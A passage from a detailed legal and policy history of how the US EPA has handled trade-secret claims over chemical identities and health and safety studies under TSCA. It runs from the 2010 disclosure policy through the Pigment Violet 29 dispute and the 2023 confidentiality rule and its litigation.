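By the 2000s, EPA was posting substantial risk notices on its website, but many did not identify the chemical. *Comments on EPA's Notice of General Practice of Reviewing Confidentiality Claims* (2010), by the environmental law group Earthjustice and two dozen other organisations, cites EPA statistics for fiscal years 2006 to 2009. Nearly 70% of the notices contained a confidentiality claim, and in more than 40% the company claimed the chemical's name as confidential. Both figures were much higher than the averages Hampshire found for the 1980s.

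In November 2009 the chemical company BASF sent EPA the results of a test on pregnant rats. The fetuses weighed, on average, 70% as much as those in the control group. Two had cleft palates, four had severe swelling and fourteen had twisted limbs. The public version of BASF's notice called the chemical an "Optionally Substituted Aromatic Substance". Aromatic substances are a huge family of compounds built around rings of atoms, and "optionally substituted" means other atoms may or may not be attached to the ring. A pregnant laboratory technician could have read the whole public notice without learning whether she worked with the substance.

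Another BASF notice that month reported that a crop protection product caused serious eye damage in rabbits. The notice identified the two active ingredients only by their chemical classes. In a notice from April 2010, an unnamed company warned that an unnamed chemical had caused heart inflammation in every group of rats that inhaled it.

A toxicity result warns people only if they can connect it to something they make, buy or breathe. Scientists also need the chemical's name to look up other studies of it and check whether the results agree. Earthjustice notes that EPA observed in its 1994 plan that manufacturers had often taken voluntary precautions as soon as they read about a new hazard, but could not do so if the notice did not identify the chemical.

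State officials had a similar problem. With the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, Illinois studied how it could use confidential TSCA data. According to GAO, the state's regulators found the toxicity data useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans, so that rescue workers would know about highly toxic chemicals at a site. Local fire crews elsewhere did not have that information.

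### EPA's early rules on names

EPA's regulations had long treated a chemical's name as part of the study. Under its rules on existing studies, chemical identity was "part of, or underlying data to," a health and safety study, and under its rules on new chemicals, it was "always part" of one.

EPA's rules for new chemicals, *Confidentiality and Public Access to Information*, date from 1983. They require EPA to reject a confidentiality claim for information in a safety study unless the information falls within the process limit or the mixture limit, or is unrelated to the chemical's effects. Unrelated information includes the company's name, costs and advertising plans.

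EPA's third ground was different for the chemical's name, which a company could keep secret if it was "not necessary to interpret" the study. This allowance was not in the Act, and Earthjustice thought it conflicted with the exclusion. The Hampshire researchers doubted that any reputable scientist would ever call a chemical's identity unnecessary for interpreting data on its effects. If EPA's lawyers had applied the allowance as they understood it, companies could rarely have used it.

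A company that claimed the name of a new chemical as confidential had to supply a generic name that was "only as generic as necessary" and revealed as much of the structure as possible. The claim lasted until the company began to manufacture the chemical. The company then had to make the claim again and tell EPA how a competitor could use the name, whether the company had patented the chemical, and whether a competitor could identify it by analysing a product on sale. If the company had submitted a safety study, it also had to explain how the name would reveal a process or the proportions of a mixture.

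These questions are sensible, because a company can hardly claim that its rivals don't know what a chemical is if they can buy it in any hardware shop and analyse it. But the answers helped only if someone at EPA read them critically, and the questions did not apply to substantial risk notices.

### The two notices of 2010

EPA changed its policy in two steps. The first, announced on January 21 in *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities Submitted under Section 8(e)* (2010), dealt with the easiest cases. EPA's inventory of chemicals in US commerce has a public part and a confidential part. Until then, if a company asked EPA to hide a chemical's name in a substantial risk notice, EPA generally did so even if the name was on the public part of the inventory. This secrecy still helped the company, because the inventory shows only that the chemical is in commerce, while a notice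 connects it to a particular danger. EPA now said it expected to reject these claims. The name was already public, and so was anything a chemist could infer from it about the process.

EPA took the second and more controversial step on May 27, in *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities Contained in Health and Safety* (2010). It extended the policy to all health and safety studies companies submitted under TSCA, and to chemicals not on the public inventory. From August, it would review both new and old claims. EPA expected to reject a claim that a chemical's name was confidential unless the name explicitly contained process information or revealed the proportions of a mixture. It also said it would read the "not necessary to interpret" allowance narrowly.

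The main question was when a chemical's name discloses the process for making it. Companies had argued that a skilled competitor who learned what a chemical was could work out how to make it, so the name should fall within the process limit. GMA, a trade group for makers of consumer goods, made this argument in a comment on Denison's *A thing of beauty*, an article that praised the new policy. GMA wrote that a name could give an experienced chemist with a laboratory a "roadmap" for producing the chemical.

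EPA answered that the end product of a process is not the process. A competitor that worked out a method would get it from its own expertise, its research or published sources, not from EPA. EPA gave the example of formaldehyde, which any chemist knows can be made by oxidising methanol, although the name itself doesn't disclose that. If a name disclosed a process whenever a chemist could think of one, nearly every name would be secret despite the exclusion.

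This reading of the process limit is sound, and the practical objection to it is weaker than it looks. If chemists know only one way to make a substance, the method is not much of a secret. A company loses something if competitors learn from the name that the substance is worth making, but the process limit doesn't cover that loss.

EPA accepted that some names describe a process, including those of many polymers, which are large molecules built from many smaller units. EPA's example was "safflower oil, polymer with adipic acid, glycerol and phthalic anhydride", which is close to a list of the polymer's ingredients.

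The other main group consists of substances with an unknown or variable composition, such as petroleum fractions and plant extracts. Because such a substance has no single molecular structure, its name often describes where it came from and how the manufacturer processed it. In EPA's example, "Distillates (petroleum), chemically neutralized light paraffinic", the words "chemically neutralized" describe a processing step. EPA would keep names like these secret if the company had claimed them as confidential, but it might remove the process information and release the rest if the remaining words still identified the substance.

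The policy also threatened the confidential part of the inventory, because once EPA had released a chemical's name in a safety study, the company would find it hard to argue that the chemical's presence on the inventory was still secret. EPA therefore planned to review the confidentiality claims for the study and the inventory together.

### The review of 22,000 filings

EPA aimed to review more than 22,000 old filings between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. According to EPA's *Basic Information on Effort to Review Claims of Confidential Business Information (CBI)*, these filings might contain a safety study, and in each one a company had claimed a chemical's name as confidential. EPA also began checking new claims as they arrived if they concerned chemicals in commerce. If a company would not give up an invalid claim, EPA sent it a formal decision and published the information on the 31st day,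 unless the company had gone to court.

EPA first asked companies to review their old claims and withdraw any they no longer needed. Then, in February 2011, it sent formal decisions to five companies about 14 chemicals. The first release followed on March 24, when EPA published the names of the chemicals in 42 studies. Denison (2011), in *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies*, found that all but one came from substantial risk notices. DuPont had submitted at least 11 of the 42, and probably 14, and had given up most of its claims voluntarily. Five came from Givaudan, a fragrance company, and three from Procter & Gamble. The company's name was still blacked out in ten of the studies.

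EPA staff told Denison that the release included every study covered by the February decisions, and he inferred that none of the five companies had gone to court. Without a lawsuit, no judge ruled on whether EPA had read the exclusion correctly in these cases.

Forty-two studies were few for a review of 22,000 filings, and Denison hoped that hundreds or thousands more would follow. Companies continued to give up claims. EPA's *Policy Changes To Ensure CBI Is Claimed Only for Appropriate Information* gives two explanations. Some companies agreed that a claim had been improper from the beginning. In other cases the name had been a real secret at first but had lost its value over time. The second explanation supports time limits, since under the old system a claim could last for decades after the secret had lost its value.

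### Whether a study includes the name

In 2011 EPA proposed to go further by amending its rules for new chemicals, including the allowance for withholding names that were "not necessary to interpret" a study. The proposal went to the White House for review. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, attacked both the proposal and the 2010 policy in a January 2012 paper. Duvall and Franz published the same arguments that March. Earthjustice, the Environmental Defense Fund and six other groups answered in a letter to the White House (Earthjustice's *CBI*, 2012).

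Duvall and Franz argue from the text of the Act that the exclusion refers to studies and never mentions chemical names. In their view, it makes information about a chemical's effects public but leaves other secrets in the same study under the ordinary protection. They point out that EPA allowed companies to withhold financial statistics and product codes from a study, though neither of the exclusion's two limits covers them. They argue that if EPA could recognise exceptions Congress had not written, it could recognise one for secret names.

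This is a good objection to a strictly literal reading. But EPA's rules reasonably let companies keep information secret if it was unrelated to a chemical's effects. That covers a product code, but not the identity of the chemical the animals swallowed, without which a liver study is of little use. Duvall and Franz's reading also makes the two limits largely unnecessary, because if the exclusion opened only information about effects, manufacturing processes would have been secret without them.

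Their second argument concerns new chemicals. When EPA receives a premanufacture notice, it must announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and Section 5 tells it to identify the chemical there by generic class unless the public interest requires more detail. Duvall and Franz say it would make no sense for Congress to protect a name in the announcement and then disclose it in the study. Earthjustice replied that the generic-name provision applies only to the announcements. Congress could have had a reason to treat the two differently. More than 80% of premanufacture notices contained no safety study, so for most new chemicals there was no test result for which the public needed the name.

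Duvall and Franz also cite a 1972 Senate report on an early version of TSCA. The senators expected that a scientist who knew a chemical's family could still make good use of published test results. The scientist would have reason to question results that differed greatly from what was known about similar chemicals. The report is weak evidence of what the exclusion means, because the exclusion first appeared in a bill four years later. Earthjustice relied on the House committee's 1976 remark that EPA could list the ingredients of a mixture. That remark is more persuasive because it concerns the exclusion itself.

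The senators' point does explain how generic names can be useful, and Duvall and Franz base their main proposal on it. EPA would let companies leave secret names out of studies but require a generic name that described the structure in enough detail for toxicologists to search for research on related compounds. Companies would also have to justify each claim at the start.

Even a good generic name can cover close chemical relatives with very different effects, though it would be better than "Optionally Substituted Aromatic Substance". For example, "simple alcohol" would accurately describe both ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and methanol, which has one carbon atom fewer and can blind people who drink it.

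Duvall and Franz make a stronger argument when they compare TSCA with other laws. Between 1972 and 1986 Congress passed five other statutes on the disclosure of health and environmental information about chemicals, and they say that all five protected secret identities. The right-to-know law of 1986, under which companies made so few claims, let them keep only a chemical's name secret. GAO reported in 1994 that Sweden allowed fewer kinds of confidentiality claim than the United States but generally let companies keep a chemical's identity confidential. These examples show that a government can publish results while protecting names, but not that Congress chose to do so in TSCA, whose exclusion has its own list of what stays secret.

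The industry's best legal argument was probably that for nearly thirty years EPA's own rules had allowed companies to withhold some names that neither limit covered, and companies had submitted studies on that understanding. But under the same rules the name had always counted as part of the study, so a company that read them carefully had fair warning.

### The argument about innovation

Duvall and Franz extend the old argument about pesticide data to chemical names. They argue that companies will invent fewer new chemicals if EPA publishes the names. A new chemical or mixture usually costs millions of dollars to develop. Many can't be patented, particularly mixtures of known substances, which small businesses often sell. If competitors can copy the product, the inventor might make it in a country that keeps names secret, or not develop it at all. Duvall and Franz add that some of the lost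 chemicals would have been safer replacements for ones already in use.

They quote a 1980 government report on how a competitor could benefit from a safety study that names a chemical. The study may reveal that the chemical has commercial value, or that a company uses it in a particular process. According to the report, this is a particular concern for catalysts and intermediates, which companies use during manufacture and which may not be detectable in the finished product. A competitor can often identify an ingredient in a paint by analysing the paint, but it can't do that with a catalyst that never leaves the factory. Naming such a chemical in a published study could reveal a secret that would otherwise have lasted for years.

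So the mechanism is plausible, but the size of the harm is unknown. To show the value of trade secrets, Duvall and Franz cite $37 billion in American exports of industrial processes in 2007, a category that includes patent licences and the use of trade secrets. The figure covers far more than chemicals, and it doesn't measure what a company would lose if EPA published a chemical's name. Earthjustice complained that the industry had offered "no quantification or meaningful analysis" of the harm. At a meeting with White House officials, industry representatives had given one example, a new Procter & Gamble chemical whose notice contained an unusually large number of safety studies.

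Earthjustice also accused the industry of ignoring how openness helps innovation. A manufacturer that learns of a hazard in a competitor's product may develop a safer one. Like the industry's claim, this is plausible but needs evidence. Neither side offered a measurement of how disclosure affected the number of new chemicals or companies' research spending. One could start by comparing new chemicals with and without safety studies before and after 2010, though companies that run many tests probably differ from the rest in other ways.

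Most premanufacture notices contained no safety study, so the policy did not affect most new chemicals. This limits the damage it could have done to innovation. But a company that tested a new chemical before notifying EPA risked losing the secrecy of the chemical's name, a risk it could avoid by not testing. If names are as valuable as the industry says, the policy gave companies a reason to put off testing.

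The two sides largely agreed on procedure. Duvall and Franz accepted that companies should have to give reasons when they claim a name as confidential and renew their claims later, and Earthjustice welcomed both ideas. EPA had considered the same measures in its 1994 plan. In August 2014, Earthjustice was still asking EPA to limit how long confidentiality claims last, in a petition for the Environmental Defense Fund and four other groups (*Petition for rulemaking to establish time limits for confidentiality claims*, 2014).

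## 2016 to 2021: the rewritten law and the Pigment Violet 29 dispute

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law on June 22, 2016. It amended TSCA to include the time limits on confidentiality claims that Earthjustice had asked for in 2014, along with several other reforms. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them and renew them after ten years. The exclusion of health and safety studies from confidentiality protection stayed largely the same. Yet in its first draft risk evaluation under the new law, for Pigment Violet 29, EPA withheld all 24 company studies it relied on.

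### Making a claim under the new law

A company must now claim confidentiality when it submits the information. Under the U.S. Code, it must state that it has:

- taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- determined that no other federal law requires the information to be public
- a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position
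- a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering

An official of the company must certify that the statements and any supporting reasons are true.

The company must also substantiate its claim unless the information is one of seven kinds: manufacturing processes, marketing and sales, suppliers and customers, the full composition of a mixture, the specific use of a chemical, production volumes, and the identity of a chemical not yet on sale.

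EPA has 90 days to approve or deny a confidentiality claim that needs substantiation. It must review every such claim to hide a chemical's identity and a representative sample of at least 25% of the others. If EPA misses the deadline, the claim stands. If it denies the claim, it must give written reasons and wait 30 days before releasing the information. If the company sues during that time, EPA generally can't release the information until the court rules.

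EPA also became stricter about defective confidentiality claims. In July 2019 it announced that it would stop warning companies about them. If a company left out the substantiation and certification, EPA would treat the whole document as public. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) reported the change in an article for companies that own safety studies, and accepted that the burden of making a proper claim belonged on the company.

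The 2016 Act also let more people see confidential information. State governments can obtain it if they agree to protect it, as can doctors, nurses and emergency responders who need it to treat patients or deal with a chemical release. Local fire crews had lacked this kind of access in the 1990s. If EPA bans a chemical, the agency must presume that information about the chemical is no longer protected, though the manufacturer can ask for an exception.

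EPA took three and a half years to publish its first decisions under the new procedure. Denison (2020), in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, examined the 667 decisions and found that EPA had approved 91.3% of the claims in full and 6.4% in part. EPA explained 608 of the approvals with the same sentence, stating only that the company had met the requirements. Denison added that EPA had avoided mentioning reverse engineering in its reviews until April 2019, when a court ordered it to consider the question.

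The approval rate alone doesn't show that the reviews were lax, because the new requirements might have discouraged weak claims. The individual files are more worrying. In one premanufacture notice, EPA approved all the claims although the company had replaced an eight-page safety data sheet with a single blank page. EPA also let companies hide the chemical's name in at least 23 substantial risk notices. In 13 of these cases, the companies' own explanations indicated that the chemical was on sale. Denison argued that neither the process limit nor the mixture limit covered the names, though he could not see them. If he was right, EPA was approving claims it would have rejected under its 2010 policy.

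When EPA lets a company keep a chemical's name secret, it must assign the chemical a unique identifier and use it in everything it publishes about that chemical. A reader can then tell that a rat study and a factory report concern the same substance without learning what it is. EPA had assigned 449 identifiers by December 2019. But Denison found 369 new chemicals that companies had begun to make since the reform and that EPA listed only by generic names. Half of them had no identifier.

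### The first claims expire

Most confidentiality claims last ten years, but a company can repeatedly request extensions of up to ten years each. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must request an extension at least 30 days before. Claims for the seven kinds of information that need no substantiation don't expire. These kinds include manufacturing processes and the full composition of mixtures, so a company can usually keep the information within the exclusion's two limits secret indefinitely.

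Once a chemical is on sale, a claim to keep its name secret expires after ten years. The ten years run from the first approved claim by any company after June 22, 2016. If one company claimed a name in August 2016 and another claimed the same name in 2023, both claims would expire in August 2026.

EPA described the procedure that January in *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). On April 23 it published its first list, of 294 claims that would expire between June 22 and August 1. The list included claims in premanufacture notices and substantial risk notices, according to Wiley Rein's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). EPA expected the expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reported that officials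 were "scrambling" to prepare the online system, and that companies worried about tracking old claims after staff changes. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) confirmed that the first claims had begun to expire by the middle of the year.

When a claim expires, EPA may release the information without further notice, but it doesn't have to. If EPA is late in warning a company or reviewing its request, it keeps the information secret until it has done so. In *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), EPA told companies that it must review every extension request, not just a quarter of them. But a company can rely on the reasons it gave ten years earlier, unless it is claiming a chemical's name. This is in some tension with the Act, which requires the company to substantiate "the need to extend the period". The time limit will probably remove claims that companies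 don't care enough to renew, but its effect on the rest depends on how critically EPA reads old explanations.

### "Formulas (including molecular structures)"

The process limit covers information "that discloses processes", and the 2016 Act added "including formulas (including molecular structures)". On the narrow reading, EPA can release a structure unless it actually discloses a process. On the wide reading, Congress mentioned formulas and structures because it considered them inherently revealing, so they are always protected.

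The wide reading makes the words "that discloses processes" pointless as applied to formulas. Its defenders can argue that the new words would otherwise change nothing, since EPA's 2010 policy already protected names that revealed a process, but Congress sometimes writes an agency's practice into law to settle it. Congress also used a clearer term elsewhere in section 14, where the exemption from substantiation for new chemicals covers the "specific chemical identity", including the name and molecular formula. If Congress had wanted to keep every identity out of published studies, it could have used the same term in the exclusion.

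The narrow reading is therefore better, but it doesn't settle what "discloses" means. In 2010 EPA asked whether a chemical's name explicitly contained process information, as "chemically neutralized" does. A drawing of a molecule never describes a manufacturing step this way, so it can disclose a process only if a chemist can infer the process from it. The new words therefore give some support to the industry's old argument that an identity can be a "roadmap" for a competitor.

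They don't show how much inference is enough. One reasonable answer is that a structure discloses a process if it points to a particular starting material or method, as the repeating units of some polymers do. A structure would not disclose a process merely because a chemist could think of several ways to make the molecule.

### A purple pigment and 24 studies

C.I. Pigment Violet 29 (PV29) colours car paint, plastics, ink and artists' watercolours. In December 2016 EPA chose it as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the amended law. In a draft evaluation published in November 2018, EPA concluded that the pigment presented no unreasonable risk to people or the environment.

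EPA relied on 24 company studies, 17 of them about human health. The companies had claimed the studies were confidential in full, and EPA published "robust summaries" instead. The manufacturers had written these summaries to register the pigment under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals. EPA said it had checked the summaries against the full reports.

At first EPA justified the secrecy by treating the studies as CBI under TSCA. This was hard to defend, because the exclusion covers studies of any chemical on the market, and its two limits can't cover every page of a toxicity report. Even Bergeson (2019), in *EPA Releases 24 Study Reports Used to Develop the Draft Risk Evaluation*, wrote that the companies had "erroneously" claimed the entire reports as CBI.

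Environmental groups filed a FOIA request, and in December 2018 EPA asked the companies to substantiate their confidentiality claims. According to EPA's *Summary of External Peer Review and Public Comments and Disposition* (2021), the companies dropped their claims to 15 studies and narrowed the other nine. EPA published all 24 studies in March 2019, with parts of those nine blacked out.

EPA gave a different legal reason for these redactions. It said section 14 of TSCA "did not govern these studies" because the exclusion applies to a study "submitted under" TSCA, and a foreign manufacturer had provided the data voluntarily. EPA therefore applied FOIA's ordinary rules on confidential information and approved the remaining claims.

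*Continued Withholding of Pigment Violet 29 Health and Safety Studies* (2019), a letter from the Environmental Defense Fund and 19 other groups, disputed this. EPA had requested the studies for an evaluation that TSCA required and had then based the evaluation on them. The letter argued that this made them "submitted under" the Act. It also pointed out that the exclusion separately covers information that EPA has "otherwise obtained" from a health and safety study. This second argument is stronger, because that part of the exclusion does not mention how the study itself reached EPA.

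EPA's position also meant that it could base its evaluation of any chemical on foreign studies, while the manufacturers could decide how much of those studies the public saw. In January 2021, EPA nevertheless said it did not intend to change its decision, and the nine reports were still partly redacted.

### What outside readers found

The most important redactions were in a study by the chemical company BASF that tested for reproductive and developmental effects in rats. EPA had used the study's results to calculate whether workers were safe, but it released only about 100 of the report's 430 pages, withholding the observations of individual animals and the pathology results. The Environmental Protection Network's *Concerns About EPA Not Using Its Authority Under TSCA* (2019) explained that nobody could analyse the results independently without the data on each animal. The group, whose members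 include many former EPA staff, also noticed that EPA had left out a 90-day feeding study in rats without explanation.

Ten other studies appeared only as summaries in one ten-page BASF document. EPA either never had the full reports or was still withholding them, and the Environmental Defense Fund found both possibilities unacceptable.

Still, the release exposed a serious mistake. EPA had rated two studies of inhaled PV29 as medium quality. After the release it downgraded both to unacceptable, and it later attributed the changes in its ratings to the release and public comments. *Round 2 on PV29 reveals even deeper flaws* (Denison, 2019) noted that the company that did the studies had prominently flagged the problem with them. These were the only inhalation studies EPA had considered, so it no longer had direct evidence for its claim that breathing in the pigment was harmless.

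The full reports also made it possible to check the companies' summaries. EPA had assumed that only 0.01 milligrams of PV29 dissolve in a litre of water, and used this figure to dismiss several concerns. But the summary of a 1988 fish study gave 670 milligrams, 67,000 times as high, and the summary of a 1999 study gave "<500". The Environmental Defense Fund cited both in its comments on the draft.

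When Denison checked the European website again a few months later, the two figures were gone, with no sign that anyone had edited the summaries. He described the changes in *Industry deletions in PV29 study summaries should raise alarm bells* (2019). The full reports, which EPA had by then released, still contained the figures.

Denison suspected that someone had deleted them in response to his organisation's comments, but he didn't know who. The deletions may have been justified, because pigments usually dissolve very poorly and the high figures may have been wrong. But someone who had only the new summaries could not have known there was anything to question.

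### Why EPA changed its conclusion

EPA (2019) announced in March that releasing the studies did not change its proposed finding. In its final evaluation in January 2021, the agency reached the opposite conclusion about most uses of the pigment.

| Date | EPA's finding | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2018 | No unreasonable risk | First draft, based on the 24 withheld studies |
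| March to May 2019 | No unreasonable risk | EPA released the studies and rejected the two on inhalation |
| October 2020 | Unreasonable risk to workers in 11 of 14 uses | EPA had new test results and more information from the manufacturer |
| September 2022 | Unreasonable risk from the chemical as a whole, with 10 of 14 uses contributing | EPA made one finding for the whole chemical and stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment |

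In June 2019 EPA published a new estimate of the risk from breathing in PV29 dust, using toxicity data on a different substance, barium sulphate. That month its scientific advisers questioned the evidence on the pigment's solubility and on how much dust workers inhaled. In February 2020 EPA used section 4 to order tests of the pigment's solubility in water and in octanol, an oily alcohol, and measurements of dust in the workplace. The only US manufacturer voluntarily provided more information. EPA (2020) said these new data led it to revise its analysis and find unreasonable risks to workers.

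Publishing the 24 studies did not reveal that the pigment was dangerous. The studies had not measured how much dust workers breathed in, and EPA kept its original conclusion for more than a year after releasing them. The scientific advisers did not depend on the public release either, because EPA had given them the complete studies separately.

Disclosure still contributed to the change, because it led EPA to reject the only inhalation studies it had. Within weeks, EPA was using barium sulphate in their place. EPA might have done this anyway once its advisers had reviewed the draft, but without those studies the original conclusion was much harder to defend.

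EPA eventually identified a danger to the lungs. Long-term inhalation of the pigment can cause an abnormal increase in the cells where oxygen passes into the blood, according to EPA's *Final Risk Evaluation for C.I. Pigment Violet 29*. In January 2025 EPA proposed a rule to protect people from this risk.

### The case for the owners of the studies

Bergeson and colleagues published their article in August 2019, during the PV29 dispute. They were mainly concerned about the resale value of studies. More and more countries require safety data before a company can sell a chemical, and a company that lacks the data can pay another for access. They argued that a study becomes worthless for this purpose if EPA posts the full report online.

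A study's owner does lose if a foreign regulator lets a rival submit a published copy without paying. But a government can let people read a study without letting them use it to win approval, and American pesticide law has treated the two separately since 1978. Under REACH, too, a company that registers a chemical generally needs lawful possession of the full study or permission to refer to it. The danger is therefore greatest in countries with weaker rules. Bergeson and colleagues did not name any such countries or estimate how much owners would lose there.

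The PV29 redactions suggest that the conflict is hard to avoid completely. The companies gave up most of their confidentiality claims, but the published version of the rat study still lacked the data on individual animals. A rival might need that data to submit the study elsewhere, and a toxicologist needs it to check the study's conclusions.

Joint ownership can also prevent a company from voluntarily giving EPA a study. Several companies often own a study together, and their agreements may prohibit them from giving it to anyone else, including a government, unless the law requires it. Bergeson and colleagues also argued that companies should keep the protection that FOIA otherwise gives to information they provide voluntarily. Without it, owners would have less reason to cooperate.

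Industry had already warned EPA that it would not provide foreign studies unless EPA kept them from the public. The Environmental Defense Fund replied in its letter that EPA could order American manufacturers and importers to produce the information, and would then have to disclose it. An order would also permit disclosure under those owners' agreements that allow it when required by law. Bergeson and colleagues objected that orders would be slow and might make companies repeat existing tests.

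The PV29 order gives some evidence of how quickly EPA can get data by ordering tests. EPA issued it in February 2020 and used the results in the revised draft that October. EPA can therefore manage without volunteers, but testing for effects on reproduction takes much longer than the dust and solubility measurements in this order, and repeating an animal study would kill more animals.

Bergeson and colleagues also pointed out that section 14 permits EPA to disclose studies but does not require it to. That is true of studies nobody has requested, but the environmental groups had filed a FOIA request for the PV29 studies. The article did not discuss subsection (b)(5), which limits EPA's grounds for refusing such a request.

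They also cited a federal appeals court decision of July 2019, which held that TSCA gives EPA only a right to be informed of substantial risks, not a property interest in the information. From this they inferred that EPA should protect the owner's property when it discloses a study. But the case was about whether a company's duty to report a risk was also a duty to transfer property to the government, so it has little bearing on what EPA may publish. The Supreme Court had addressed that question more directly in *Monsanto*, holding that a company generally has no claim for compensation if it submitted its data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

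Bergeson and colleagues proposed several compromises. EPA could write its own detailed summaries, as it does for pesticides. It could let people read full reports in a reading room without copying them, or require readers to sign nondisclosure agreements. EPA summaries would at least prevent manufacturers from editing out inconvenient figures. But EPA itself had misjudged the two inhalation studies, and its summary would have repeated the mistake. A toxicologist in a reading room could have caught it, but a strict nondisclosure agreement might have stopped her from telling anyone.

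### Three years of missing warnings

During the same period, EPA almost stopped posting companies' warnings about dangerous chemicals, called substantial risk notices, on ChemView, its public chemical database. Lerner (2021), reporting for The Intercept, found that EPA posted 481 notices in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one from January 2019 until late 2021, or two by EPA's count. EPA scientists told Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government employees, that about 1,240 more notices had accumulated in that time. EPA had also stopped adding the notices to an easily searchable internal database, so its own scientists had trouble using them to assess the same chemicals.

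EPA told reporters that the employee who updated the website had retired and that the law did not require it to keep the site up to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021). It did not claim that all these notices were confidential, but anyone who wanted to see them immediately had to visit its headquarters in Washington. E&E News' *EPA’s failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* added that uploading the notices was a long manual process and that other employees had been busy revising TSCA programmes for the Trump administration.

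EPA was right that the law did not require it to post the notices. The exclusion did not create such a requirement because it only permits disclosure.

In January 2022 PEER sued EPA under FOIA. EPA resumed posting notices on January 25, by which time more than 1,300 had accumulated. PEER credited its lawsuit, while EPA (2022) described the change as the first phase of a plan to automate publication and blamed the lapse on limited resources. EPA had told The Intercept in 2021 that it intended to make the notices public as resources allowed, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped this up.

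EPA later set a goal of posting complete notices within a week of receiving them. By October 2025, it was uploading non-confidential notices to ChemView automatically, so employees no longer had to post them by hand.

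## 2022 to 2026: a new EPA rule, a court ruling and what followed

In June 2023 EPA issued a single set of rules on confidentiality claims under TSCA and defined more precisely what belongs to a health and safety study. The Environmental Defense Fund sued because it thought the definition let companies hide too much. The chemical industry sued because it thought another part of the rules would expose companies' secrets. In December 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the definition but ruled for the industry on the part it had challenged. Companies still cannot keep secret what they learn about their chemicals' effects, but they can keep secret some other information in the same reports. EPA has since postponed two other rules that would give it more health and safety information.

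### What EPA counts as outside a study

The new rules, in EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), replaced provisions scattered across several parts of the agency's regulations. EPA listed four kinds of information that may appear in the same document as a study but are not part of it:

- the company's name, address and other identifying details, including the name of the laboratory if it is part of the company or closely affiliated with it
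- internal product codes
- the names of laboratory staff, and private information about people who took part in a study or were involved in a chemical accident
- plans for product development, advertising or marketing, and costs and other financial data

The exclusion doesn't apply to this information, so a company can claim it as confidential under the ordinary rules. It may still have to give reasons. For example, a company that wants to hide its name must explain how disclosure would harm its competitive position.

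EPA based the list on its reading of "underlying information", which TSCA includes in its definition of a study. EPA took the phrase to mean the information on which the study is based. A technician's name, for example, is not the basis for a finding of liver damage. Most of the list came from EPA's older rules. Some commenters asked for more items, but EPA declined to add anything that a reader might need to interpret a study.

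EPA lets companies hide a laboratory's name only where the name would reveal the company, so the names of independent laboratories stay public. This is useful because when investigators discovered fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in the 1970s, anyone with access to the studies could have used the laboratory's name to find other doubtful results. But a company that tests its own product can hide who did the work, even though readers have more reason to suspect bias in that case. If the company has followed the rule, readers can still infer from a blacked-out name that the laboratory has close ties to the company.

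One commenter wanted EPA to let companies use a generic name in any study, as Duvall and Franz had proposed in 2012. EPA refused because under its longstanding rules the chemical's identity is always part of the study. But it added that "many chemical identity claims in health and safety studies will still be valid" because of the process and mixture limits. In 2010, by contrast, EPA had expected to reject most such claims.

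A company that claims a name as confidential must now say whether disclosing it would "release confidential process information", and explain how. This requirement doesn't specify how directly the name has to reveal the process.

### Studies that reach EPA by another route

In the Pigment Violet 29 dispute, EPA had argued that the exclusion did not cover studies a foreign manufacturer provided voluntarily. The 2023 rule makes that argument much harder to repeat. It applies TSCA's confidentiality provisions to information that EPA first obtained in some other way, if EPA has authority to collect that information under TSCA. Someone must also be using the information to meet a TSCA obligation, or EPA must be using it to carry out its work under the Act. The provisions apply even if the supplier did not intend EPA to use the information for that purpose.

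EPA used the pigment studies in a risk evaluation that TSCA required, so they clearly meet the second condition. Whether they meet the first is slightly less certain, because a company could argue that EPA has no authority to demand a study held only by a firm abroad. But EPA can order American manufacturers and importers to provide information, and it often wouldn't need the foreign firm's copy.

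Some commenters complained that this provision greatly expanded the information covered by TSCA, and others that it greatly narrowed that information. EPA replied that it was only clarifying what was already covered. EPA also kept restrictions in other laws that serve a purpose other than protecting business secrets. It therefore still cannot give pesticide studies to multinational pesticide companies, even if it uses the studies under TSCA.

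### Changes to the paperwork

A company that claims part of a study as confidential must send EPA a second copy for the public, with only the confidential parts removed. If the copy is missing or incomplete, EPA pauses its review and gives the company ten business days to correct the mistake. This is more lenient than the policy EPA announced in 2019, which was to stop warning companies about defective claims. Some commenters wanted EPA to release the information immediately. EPA answered that this would probably lead to long lawsuits, and that the public would get the information sooner if companies had a short time to fix their errors.

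EPA also required companies to file substantial risk notices electronically, which had been optional. Companies must enter health and safety data in standard international templates where these exist, and also send the full study report.

EPA estimated that the rule would affect about 1,100 firms and take them a combined 2,945 hours in the first year, at a total cost of $272,804. That is less than three hours and about $250 per firm. The estimate covers paperwork but leaves out the value of any secret a company might lose, which has been the industry's main worry.

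### The whole document or only the evaluation

The Environmental Defense Fund filed its lawsuit in June 2023. The American Chemistry Council and a trade association for fuel and petrochemical manufacturers filed theirs in August, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the cases together.

In *Final Opening Brief of Petitioner Environmental Defense Fund*, the group's lawyer, Liskow (2024), argued that a "study" is the entire report a company sends to EPA. She noted that one dictionary meaning of the word is the published report of an investigation, and that TSCA's exclusion covers "any information" from a study. Congress had allowed two limits on the exclusion, and in her view EPA could not add others.

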